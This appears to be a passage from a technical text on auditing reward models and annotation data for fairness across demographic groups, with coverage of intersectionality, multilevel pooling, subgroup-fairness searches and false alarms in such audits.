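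*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) applies demographic categories to the people described in prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent reward model, tended to score the same answer higher when the prompt described someone white or male. This is evidence about how the model treats these descriptions, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts the preferences of white or male users.

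### The case for demographic groups

Discrimination law already covers many of these categories. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including age and disability. An accuracy gap in a reward model isn't necessarily illegal, but these groups have a history of unequal treatment that a newly discovered cluster of users lacks. A chatbot that serves one of these groups badly may add to disadvantages its members already face elsewhere.

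People also know which of these groups they belong to. A retired user who learns that a model works badly for retired people can complain, switch to another product or campaign with others for a better one. If an algorithm groups users into clusters instead, they can't do any of this unless the developer reveals the clusters.

Outsiders can also check demographic claims. Li and colleagues audited reward models that others had trained, and a sceptic could repeat the test by asking new participants the same questions. Repeating an audit based on clusters would require the clustering method and enough judgments from each new person to assign them to a cluster.

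Some groups may also know more about the question. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that when annotators disagree about whether a social media post is toxic, it may be important to prioritize the group the post targets. That argument depends on what the developer wants from annotators.

### Why the purpose of annotation matters

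Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence, or exercise authority over how the system should behave.

If annotators are only meant to extend the designers' judgment, they don't need to be demographically representative. OpenAI's researchers used annotators this way for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreeing with their labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Annotators chosen this way may well resemble the designers demographically. Critics can still object that the designers should not have the final say, but recruiting more varied annotators would not address that objection if they were still selected for agreeing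 with the designers.

When annotators provide evidence, the right mix of people depends on what the developer wants to learn. A sample that mirrors the community is normally best for learning whether the community finds a word offensive, but learning whether an answer could harm someone requires people who would recognise the harm, even if they are rare. A proportional sample of 100 people would include two members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. This sample is large enough to estimate average opinion, but perhaps has too few members of that group to spot how an answer could hurt them.

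The authority role most directly requires annotators to represent the public. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developer because its members are a random and representative sample of the public. This role suits political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. Small minorities may need more seats than they would get in proportion to their numbers.

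The right response to an accuracy gap can therefore depend on the topic. If a reward model matches one age group's judgments about medication doses less often than other groups', that group may have been wrong more often, and the developer should check the facts before changing the model. When the gap is on political controversies, the group has less say than others in how the model behaves.

Agis Lerner and colleagues asked annotators for their own opinions and for their guesses about the average American. LGBTQ+ annotators differed significantly from others in their guesses but not in their own opinions. Two groups can hold different opinions without either being mistaken, but if their average guesses about the same fact differ, at least one group's average must be wrong. A developer who trained on the guesses would be training partly on these errors, and giving every group equal weight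 would not remove them.

Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities, such as style, factual accuracy and offensiveness. Demographic audits would then have to report accuracy per group separately for each quality, because agreement means different things for different qualities.

### Group averages and individual people

The main objection to demographic groups is that they are poor guides to individuals. Inferring an individual's behavior from a group average is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. For example, even if women on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, many women will rate it as less toxic than the average man does.

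In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict individual ratings of toxic comments. They used 111,780 ratings from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model had a shared language model followed by a separate layer for each annotator. In a second version, they inserted layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as all annotators aged 25 to 34. In a third, they shuffled annotators among groups of the same sizes to check whether any gain came from the demographic information or just from the extra layers.

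The models' scores are macro-average F1, which weights toxic and non-toxic ratings equally. For women, the basic model scored 62.2, the version with gender layers 62.3 and the version with shuffled groups 62.4. For men, the same models scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The demographic layers made no significant difference for any group by gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

The basic model had already been trained on about 17 ratings per annotator, so this experiment shows only that demographics add little once a model has learned from a person's past judgments. A chatbot often has no data on a new user. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Beyond Demographics*, using 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including the safety of chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Adding an annotator's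 age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions for people in the training data, but adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographic information barely improved predictions. The improvement for people in the training data came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes, which had worked like an ID number.

Demographics may be more useful when they relate directly to the content being rated. Gupta and colleagues built a toxicity model that uses both the annotator's group and the group a post targets. It uses no other information about individual annotators. They report better predictions of each group's ratings on two datasets. This is compatible with the earlier results, because predicting how a group will rate a post is easier than predicting how each of its members will. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues had also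 expected larger benefits for groups the comments often mention.

A group can be at a real disadvantage even when group membership only weakly predicts individual preferences. Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 62% of A and 52% of B prefer a short answer to a long one. Group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in people's choices. A reward model that ranks the short answer first for everybody is right for 62% of A and 52% of B, or 57% of people overall. Giving the model each person's group would improve its probabilities slightly but not its accuracy, because most people in both groups prefer the short answer.

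Yet accuracy differs by 10 points between A and B. If the policy always gives short answers, 380 people in A and 480 in B get the answer they like less. With one comparison per person, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so an audit would almost certainly detect it. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group labels improve predictions, not whether a model serves every group equally well, so their experiments do not rule out this kind of disadvantage.

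The group label is much less useful for fixing the problem. Giving everyone in B long answers would please only 480 of them, compared with 520 before. To help the people in B who prefer long answers, the developer has to find out who they are by asking them or learning from their choices.

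## Combining demographic categories

As the example of 400 users showed, an audit that checks one attribute at a time can miss people whom a model serves badly because of a combination of attributes. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality for this problem in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). Splitting people by several attributes at once can reveal the problem, but the groups soon become too small to measure well.

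### A disadvantage that neither category shows

One of Crenshaw's examples is a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid people off by seniority. A federal court refused to consider a claim on behalf of Black women as a group. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the women join another lawsuit about race. Other courts have accepted claims that combine race and sex.

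Statisticians describe such a disadvantage with an interaction term:

accuracy = baseline + effect of gender + effect of age + interaction.

Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 80% for men under 60, 76% for women under 60 and 75% for men over 60. If the effects of gender and age add up, accuracy for women over 60 is 80 − 4 − 5 = 71%. If it is actually 63%, the interaction is −8 points. Among the 400 users, age and region had no effect on average, and the differences between the four groups came entirely from the interaction between age and region.

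Intersections of gender and age matter even when the two effects simply add together, with no interaction. In that case, women over 60 would still be the worst-served group at 71%, 9 points behind men under 60, but separate audits by gender and by age would show gaps of only 4 and 5 points.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. Accuracies of 95%, 90%, 90% and 85% have no interaction in percentage points. But many studies model odds, and on that scale the fourth group's accuracy would be about 81% without an interaction, so 85% indicates a positive one.

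### How quickly the groups multiply

Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 groups. A panel of 300 annotators would leave at least 724 of them empty. If every group were equally common, about 260 would have at least one annotator, and about 224 of those would have exactly one. Agis Lerner and colleagues use an ensemble with one classifier per group, so most of its classifiers would then be trained on one person's answers.

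Combining fewer attributes leaves more people in each group. Any two of the five make 16 groups with about 19 people each, and any three make 64 groups with about five. Larger panels also increase the data per group, but slowly. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare chatbots. When they split the comparisons by age, ethnicity and politics together, the median group had 105 comparisons, and 47% of groups had fewer than 100.

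### How a multilevel model works

Multilevel models keep small groups in the analysis without taking their raw averages at face value. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, used them to study how annotators rate the safety of chatbot conversations. Their models give each rating a hidden score, which is a sum of four kinds of terms:

- A conversation effect, because some conversations look worse to everybody.
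- An annotator effect, because some people are stricter than others.
- Group effects for race or ethnicity, gender, age and education.
- Interactions, such as an extra effect for South Asian women.

A formula then turns the score into probabilities of "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". The annotator effect also accounts for the correlation among each person's ratings.

The models are Bayesian, so they start with a probability distribution for each unknown effect and update it with the data. The updated distribution gives a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true effect if the model's assumptions are right.

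Partial pooling goes a step further. It treats the groups' true values as draws from one distribution, and estimates from the data how widely that distribution spreads. In the simplest case,

estimate = overall average + w × (group's measured average − overall average),

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance).

Suppose true accuracy averages 75% across groups, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the variance between groups is 25. Suppose also that measured accuracy varies among people in the same group with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the sampling variance of a group's average is 400 divided by the number of people in the group. The table shows the estimated true accuracy of a group whose measured accuracy is 55%.

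| People in the group | Sampling variance | Weight w | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 16 | 25 | 0.50 | 65% |
| 64 | 6.25 | 0.80 | 59% |

The estimate can also move towards the sum of the separate effects of age, gender and other attributes, instead of the overall average. This sum is usually a better guess for a small group because it uses the data on each attribute.

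Researchers who study health and social inequality often use a multilevel model called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* explains how it separates variation between intersections from variation among people within them. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* applies it to 180 combinations of gender, age, migration background and education, partly because pooling reduces false positives in small groups. Pooling still needs a fair amount of data, since the model has to estimate the variance between groups. *An intersectional analysis providing more precise information on inequities in self-rated health* uses a simpler method because its database was relatively small.

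Homan and colleagues pooled the annotator and conversation effects but not the interactions, which they shrank only weakly towards zero. Interaction estimates for small groups can therefore be very uncertain. For East Asian annotators with "other" education, the interaction has an odds ratio of 1.0 and an interval from about 0.05 to 25, so the data provide almost no information about the effect of this combination.

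### What the chatbot safety ratings showed

Homan and colleagues analysed the two sets of conversations in DICES, 1,340 in total, with ratings from 252 annotators. They counted a conversation as unsafe for an annotator if that person answered "unsafe" to any of 16 to 24 questions about it.

The clearest result that an analysis of single attributes would miss is that East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men, the reverse of the overall pattern. In the model without interactions, women had 1.25 times men's odds of giving a less safe rating. With interactions, the ratio was 1.27 among White annotators, but 1.27 × 0.465, or about 0.59, among East Asian annotators. The interval for the 0.465 interaction, 0.23 to 0.93, excludes 1, although the estimate rests on only 24 East Asian annotators. South Asian women seemed stricter than their gender and ethnicity would separately predict,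 but the interval for that interaction, 0.87 to 2.83, includes 1.

Homan and colleagues also conclude that race and ethnicity affect ratings only in combination with other factors, but their own simpler model, which has no interactions, contradicts this. In that model, South Asian annotators had 3.1 times White annotators' odds of a less safe rating, Indigenous annotators 2.3 times and East Asian annotators 0.53 times, and all three intervals exclude 1. These effects look weaker in the larger model because its coefficients for race describe only a reference group, such as college-educated men in the first phase of data collection, not the average member of each ethnic group.

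In another large interaction, South Asian annotators reacted much more strongly than White annotators to the conversations in the third phase. This may partly reflect which country the South Asian annotators were in, because the first two phases recruited people in both India and the United States, and the third only in the United States.

The results for Indigenous annotators come from ten people. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, three times the rise among White annotators. Homan and colleagues highlight that Indigenous annotators with at most a high school education were more likely to report unsafe content. The odds ratio for this interaction was 3.1, but its interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7, so the data are compatible with no effect.

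Adding interactions barely improved predictions, raising the average log probability of a held-out rating by about 0.00025. But the model had already learned from each annotator's other ratings, as in the experiment by Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, so this is a weak test of whether intersections matter.

### Agreement about the safety of images

Large, equal groups make intersections easier to study. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 630 people, with roughly 19 to 23 in each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated the harmfulness of about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with the prompts that produced them.

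The group association index is the agreement within a group divided by the agreement between members and non-members. On the scale used for agreement within a group, 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. An index above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

| Group | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index | Significant after correction |
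|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 0.251 | 0.242 | 1.04 | No |
| Black | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 | Yes |
| Gen Z and Black | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Millennial and Black | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Gen X and Black | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 | No |
| Gen Z and White | 0.303 | 0.255 | 1.19 | No |
| South Asian women | 0.286 | 0.248 | 1.15 | No |

Rastogi and colleagues tested 31 combinations of two attributes. Eight had an index significant at the 5% level, whereas chance would produce between one and two. Only two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the other six may be real differences that the study was too small to confirm.

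When annotators were grouped by ethnicity alone, Black annotators stood out, mainly because they agreed less with everyone else. Grouping by both ethnicity and age suggests that the shared perspective is concentrated among younger Black annotators, who agreed unusually often with one another. However, an index that is significant for one age group but not for another does not prove that the two groups differ.

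These findings suggest that a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings could fail to reflect a group's distinctive view. They do not show that a model serves young Black users badly, because the index compares people only with one another.

*Whose View of Safety?*, a later paper on the same project, tried to make a small language model imitate the groups by naming an annotator's gender, age and ethnicity in the prompt. The correlation between the model's ratings and those of people was 0.02 without these details and 0.23 with them. Naming the wrong group would be a useful control, since the longer prompt may have helped for reasons unrelated to demographics.

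### Which intersections models resemble

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) asked which annotators language models most resemble when they judge offensive or hateful posts. They tested four small models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets.

For each human label, they calculated how badly it fitted the model's probabilities. With five possible labels, this misfit is 0 if the model puts all its probability on the annotator's choice, 0.16 if it spreads its probability evenly, and 0.4 if it is certain of a different label. They summarised each annotator by the three quartiles of their misfits. They then created a "ghost annotator" by summarising the model in the same way, but only on posts where it chose a label that no human had chosen. They found the quarter of human annotators most similar to the ghost annotator and counted how many came from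 each of ten combinations of age, gender and region. If group membership made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in that quarter.

All the human annotators in this comparison came from one dataset. When the ghost annotator came from any of the other three datasets, the group least similar to it was always men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, with 21% to 22% similarity. The most similar group was always women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, with 28% to 29%. Lai and colleagues attribute this consistency to biases in the text used to pretrain all the models.

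These differences are small enough to be noise. With 169 men in the first group and 133 women in the second, both percentages are about one standard error from 25%, and the most extreme of ten groups would typically be further from 25% by chance. The agreement among models adds little evidence, because every comparison ranks the same annotators. In one dataset, two models produced identical percentages for all ten groups, so the ranking may depend more on the method than on the model.

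When the ghost annotator came from the same dataset as the humans, the share of young men from sub-Saharan Africa in the closest quarter varied by model, from 13% for the smaller Llama model to 27% for the larger one. The 13% is stronger evidence of a real difference because it is more than three standard errors below 25%, but it comes from only one model.

Other recent work also finds modest or inconsistent demographic effects. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), models agreed more with some groups than others, but which groups varied by dataset, and the probability of agreeing with any group was between 0.46 and 0.55. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) used a multilevel model of how people label sexist tweets. The tweets mattered much more than who labelled them, and demographic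 variables and residual error together accounted for 8% of the variance.

Petrova and colleagues found that chatbot preferences differed clearly by age. Among 28 chatbots, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Their statistical model partially pools these effects but includes no interactions between demographic categories, so it can't be used to detect a preference specific to, say, older Black Americans.

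Interactions between demographic attributes accounted for 7% to 50% of the variance between groups in how often people called a comparison a tie, depending on the country and the pair of attributes. In the United States, however, the average interaction was only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Noise alone would produce 0.6 to 0.9 points, given about 10% ties and 400 to 650 comparisons per group. The largest interaction in Britain was 8.5 points, but some British groups were tiny. One had 26 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 6 points.

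### When pooling hides a real disadvantage

If all 1,024 groups had four members and a true accuracy of 75%, about 23 would have a measured accuracy of 55% or less by chance. Partial pooling would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but it also raises the estimate for a group that really is badly served. In the table above, a group of four with a measured accuracy of 55% gets an estimate of 71%, even if its true accuracy is 55%. The 95% interval of about 62% to 80% excludes the true value in that case, because the model assumes that groups so far from the average are extremely rare. Under the model, the chance that the group's accuracy is below 65% is only 9%, compared with 84% based on the group's own data alone.

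Refusing to pool groups can also hurt small ones, as another of Crenshaw's cases shows. Tommie Moore, a Black woman, accused Hughes Helicopters of discriminating by race and sex in promotions. The courts did not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so her claim had to rest on statistics about Black women alone. There were too few Black women for those statistics to prove discrimination, since promoting just two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level.

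Moore's case would have been stronger with evidence from related groups, since women in general, and to a lesser extent Black men, were also under-represented among supervisors. But at General Motors, combining the figures for all women would have hidden the problem, because the company had hired white women. Pooling helps when related groups share a disadvantage, but it can hide one that is specific to the combination, and it is often hard to tell from a small sample which kind is present. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes a dispute among researchers over whether results from MAIHDA models have been misread as evidence about intersectional disadvantage.

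A developer can at least report the raw and pooled estimates together and investigate groups where the two differ widely. An automated search can suggest further groups to check, but the best remedy is more data from people in the affected groups. In the example, increasing the group's sample from 4 to 16 people raises the weight on its own data from 0.2 to 0.5. A developer recruiting at random would need about 16,000 people to find 16 from one of 1,024 equally common groups, so they would have to recruit from that group directly.

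## Searching many subgroups for hidden unfairness

An auditor who can't guess which combinations of attributes matter can have an algorithm search through thousands of them. Computer scientists developed these searches for classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as "likely to repay a loan" and "unlikely to repay", but an auditor could also use them on a reward model. A search can only find groups that the recorded attributes describe, and some of the groups it finds will appear to be treated unfairly only by chance.

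### A condition for every group in a family

Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering when a model passes a fairness test on each listed group but badly fails some combination of them, like the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. A developer who trains a model to treat races equally and genders equally may get such a result unintentionally, because nothing in the training objective rules it out.

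Their solution is to choose a large family of groups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes, and require that for every group g in the family,

(g's share of the population) × |rate for g − overall rate| ≤ γ.

The left-hand side is the group's violation, and γ is the tolerance the developer chooses. The rate could be the share of people the classifier accepts. If it is the false positive rate, g's share counts only members whose true label is negative. A related condition, multicalibration, applies the same idea to predicted probabilities.

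Multiplying a group's violation by the group's share of the data discounts small groups, because a limited sample provides little information about them. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 independent comparisons and a model with 75% accuracy. The standard error is 4.3 percentage points for a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons and 0.9 for one that supplies 25%. Multiplying by each group's share reduces these to 0.04 and 0.2 percentage points, so the small group's weighted violation is estimated more precisely.

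The condition can cover so many groups at once because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the sample needed to estimate all combinations of yes/no attributes to a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Going from 10 attributes to 20 raises the number of combinations from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the data required.

However, this discount means the condition offers very little protection to the small intersections that worry people most. With γ = 0.01, a model that is right 75% of the time overall could be wrong about every comparison from a group with 1.3% of the users and still satisfy the condition. If 1,024 intersections are equally common, each has about 0.1% of the users, and total failure on one of them gives a violation of only 0.0007.

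### Auditing a reward model

Kearns and colleagues audit classifiers, but their method needs little change for preference learning. The auditor needs a table with one row per comparison that lists the annotator's attributes and whether the reward model predicted the annotator's choice correctly. Accuracy replaces the rate in the fairness condition, and the auditor looks for a rule, such as "under 30 and living in the south", that picks out annotators for whom accuracy is low. The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters or even the text of the answers, but does need to check whether a group's accuracy is low or high, because unusually high accuracy also violates the condition.

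In the example of 400 users, overall accuracy is 75%. Young southerners make up a quarter of the users and have an accuracy of 60%, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. Dissenters make up 40% and have an accuracy of 45%, so theirs is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The largest violation the auditor can find depends on which rules the family allows:

| Rules in the family | Worst-served group | Violation |
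|---|---|---|
| One condition, on age or region | None | 0 |
| Up to two conditions joined by "and" | Young southerners (or old northerners) | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |
| Any rule about age and region | Young southerners and old northerners together | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| Rules about behaviour | Dissenters | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 |

With γ = 0.05, the same model passes the first two audits and fails the other two. Someone still has to choose the family, just as they would the list of groups it replaces, and a developer who wanted to pass could choose a narrow one. A family that allowed every possible set of comparisons would be too broad, because it would include the set of the model's mistakes, which has a violation of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19.

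### Why a fast search can miss the worst group

Finding a badly served group amounts to predicting the model's mistakes. In the example, an auditor could guess that the model is wrong about every young southerner and right about everyone else. This would correctly identify 40% of the mistakes and 80% of the accurate predictions, for a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A larger violation always means a better prediction of the mistakes, and vice versa.

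Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. "Weak" means that the rule only has to do slightly better than guessing, and "agnostic" means that the family may contain no rule that fits the data well. The task is hard for computers even with simple families, such as combinations of yes/no attributes, or weighted sums of attributes with a cutoff. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, so it is just as hard. Under standard assumptions, any search that finishes in a reasonable time will fail on some datasets, however much data the auditor has.

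Finding unfairly treated groups can be hard even when the groups are large and the data are simple. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, study attributes that follow independent bell curves. Each group consists of everyone on one side of a cutoff through the centre, so it contains exactly half the population. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a problem on which some modern encryption relies, is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, once there are enough attributes, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a group whose violation is even a hundredth as large as the worst one.

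If a search finds a group for which the model is less accurate, the result is convincing because anyone can check it by computing the model's accuracy on that group. Finding no such group is much weaker evidence that the model is fair to every group in the family, because the algorithm may have missed one.

For preference data, a shortage of people is usually a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power. Li and colleagues used nine attributes in their audit with PRISM. If each attribute had five values, there would be about 2 million combinations. A computer could check them all, but PRISM has only 1,500 participants. The hardness results matter more for richer profiles and for rules that weigh many attributes together.

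In practice, auditors use ordinary learning methods that work well on many datasets but aren't guaranteed to work. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression. For a reward model, the regression would use an annotator's attributes to predict how likely the model is to be wrong, and the candidate group would be all annotators with above-average predicted error.

This shortcut fails on the 400 users. Age and region have no effect on average, so the regression gives both a weight of zero and finds no group, although a violation of 0.0375 exists. An auditor can avoid this particular failure by also checking every pair of attributes directly or by adding the product of each pair to the regression.

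### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train a fairer model. They set up a game between two algorithms. The learner proposes models and the auditor looks for groups that those models treat unfairly. The version they tested works as follows:

1. The learner trains a model to make as few errors as possible, without regard to fairness.
2. The auditor finds the group with the largest violation, averaged over all the models so far. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor sets a penalty for that group.
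3. The learner trains a new model to minimise its error plus the average of the penalties from all previous rounds.
4. The two repeat the last two steps, often thousands of times.

The final product is a random mixture of all the models, which picks one of them at random for each decision.

The learner's objective in each round is

error + sum over groups of λ(g) × (violation of g − γ),

where λ(g) is the average penalty weight on group g so far. In any one round, the auditor puts a fixed total weight C on the worst group, or no weight anywhere if every violation is below γ. The game is in balance when the learner can't lower this objective and the auditor can't raise it. With a large enough C, the mixture at that point has close to the lowest error possible for a model that meets the condition.

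Averaging over past rounds matters because a learner that responded only to the latest penalty could help one group at the expense of another and then switch back. Suppose the auditor first penalises the model for its errors on the young southerners among the 400 users. The learner might fix those errors by doing worse on old northerners, and the auditor would then target that group. With averaging, the earlier penalty still counts, so the learner has to find a compromise between the two groups.

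Kearns and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version reaches an approximate balance in a reasonable number of rounds, provided both players can solve their own problems perfectly, which the hardness results rule out in general. They tested a simpler version, and for that one they prove only that it eventually reaches such a balance.

The choice of C weakens the guarantee further. The theorem allows violations to exceed γ by slightly more than 1/C. The experiments use C = 10, so the permitted excess is over 0.1, about four times the unconstrained model's violation on the main dataset. The support for the method therefore comes from its experimental results.

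### Results on four datasets

The original experiment used census, police and crime data on 1,994 communities in the United States. The model predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor searched for groups of communities with unusual false positive rates, using weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race. Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models, from one with 12% error and a violation of 0.025 to one with about 21% error and no measured violation. Always predicting low crime would give 30% error, so eliminating the measured violation roughly halved the model's advantage over this trivial rule.

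Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment on this dataset and three others. They compared the game with a method that equalises false positive rates only across single attributes.

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Protected attributes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | Violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 as error rose from 12% to 16% |
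| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | The single-attribute method did almost as well as the game |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3 | No convergence after about 180,000 rounds, but some useful models along the way |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | Violation fell to 0 as error rose by 2 points |

A violation of 0.026 is equivalent to a 26-percentage-point difference for a tenth of the population. On three of the four datasets, the single-attribute method left considerably more unfairness between subgroups than the game did. Fairness gerrymandering can therefore arise from ordinary training on real data, without anyone designing it.

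Kearns and colleagues checked 400 groups directly to see whether the auditor was missing violations. They limited the Communities and Crime data to two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents. The first model had a violation above 0.02 for 61% of the groups, with more false positives in communities that had many white and few black residents. The pattern had reversed by round 7 and switched back by round 13. After about 1,300 rounds, no group had a violation above 0.0028. This is good evidence that the regression shortcut worked with two attributes, but a direct check of all 18 would have been impractical.

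The main weakness is that Kearns and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness on their training data. With 18 attributes, chance alone can produce sizeable violations. If a model gave false positives to a random 10% of low-crime communities, a linear search would typically find a group with a violation of about 0.01. The initial violation of 0.026 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the supposedly fair model could easily have a violation above 0.005 on a new sample.

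The game would also take a lot of compute with a reward model. Its learner fits two linear regressions in each round, which takes moments, but retraining a model with billions of parameters more than a thousand times would rarely be practical. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) extends this kind of game to models that learn from rewards, and lists RLHF as future work. A single audit of a finished reward model takes much less compute because it needs no retraining.

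### False alarms

A search reports the most extreme group it can find, so it tends to exaggerate differences between groups. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be by testing search tools on simulated essay scores. One tool, SliceLine, looks for groups where a model has high errors. With its default setting, it found no groups in any of the simulations, even when there was a real difference. With a more sensitive setting, it flagged a group in 94% of datasets that had 100 cases and no real difference. This false alarm rate fell to 26% with 500 cases and 3% with 1,000.

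Debelak's own tool tests each attribute separately, splits people by the one most strongly related to the model's errors, and repeats this within each group until it finds no further significant difference. The better of its two versions raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of datasets. In datasets of 500 cases, it detected a moderate disadvantage 91% of the time when 100 cases were affected, but 32% of the time when 50 were. When two attributes were correlated but only one mattered, the tool identified the right one in 66% of datasets.

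The tool would miss the problem among the 400 users. It first tries to split them by a single attribute, finds no difference by age or region, and stops. Debelak tested a disadvantage that affected only boys who wrote on one topic, and the tool found it every time. But in that simulation boys did worse than girls on average, so the first split was easy to find.

Its test also assumes independent observations, so an auditor applying it to a reward model should enter each person's user accuracy instead of their separate comparisons.

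As with behavioural groups, the auditor should confirm a finding on annotators whose data was not used in the search. This may be impractical for a narrow group, because each additional demographic filter sharply shrinks the pool of available participants, as *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) notes.

A real difference can also be a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether two attributes interact. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, including caste, religion and gender identity, and had 13 open language models rate their personality and mental health. Many audits flag a combination of attributes when it lies further from the average than either attribute does alone, but this can happen without an interaction. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above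 average on depression. If the effects add up, Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, further than either group alone.

Rahul and colleagues simulated 150 datasets with no interactions between attributes, based on the real answers of three models. The usual criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs of attribute values. Their alternative, which measures how far a pair's combined effect is from the sum of its two separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09. When they rounded the simulated answers to whole points on a rating scale, as in a real questionnaire, the alternative raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, well above the intended 5%.

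On the models' real answers, the usual criterion flagged 52 pairs per model and the new one flagged 22, but only about nine pairs were flagged by both. In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. These interactions also appeared when Rahul and colleagues changed only those labels in otherwise identical descriptions, though their direction depended on the wording of the prompt. The results concern how models describe people, and Rahul and colleagues treat the flagged groups as candidates for closer study rather than as measures of harm.

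The usual criterion's "false" groups may still matter in an audit of a reward model. Older women can be the worst-served group even if the effects of gender and age add up without interacting. Kearns and colleagues' condition counts the whole shortfall, so it is the right one for finding out whom the model serves badly. A test for interactions is more useful for explaining why, and for deciding whether to fix one attribute at a time.

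### Unrecorded attributes and unfamiliar groups

A search can use only recorded attributes. If the survey of the 400 users had left out region, the auditor would find equal accuracy for young and old people and have nothing else to examine. Recorded attributes can sometimes substitute for missing ones, as an audit in the Netherlands shows.

From 2012 to 2023, a Dutch government agency scored students on how likely they were to have wrongly received a grant for living away from their parents. The score used their type of education, age and distance to their parents' home. It contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised for this discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether a search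 could have revealed the problem without data on migration background.

They used the scores and attributes of 214,599 students from 2014. Their algorithm repeatedly split the students into groups with similar attributes, concentrating on groups where the share classified as high risk varied most. They set aside a fifth of the data to test the final groups, and corrected for multiple tests.

| Group | Share of students | Classified as high risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
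|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The third group has a violation of about 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.05. Its members were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The search pointed only loosely to the students who suffered the discrimination, because most people in the third group had no non-European migration background, and the group contained only about 35% of the students who did. The differences in risk score between the groups were also to be expected, because the search used the same three attributes as the score.

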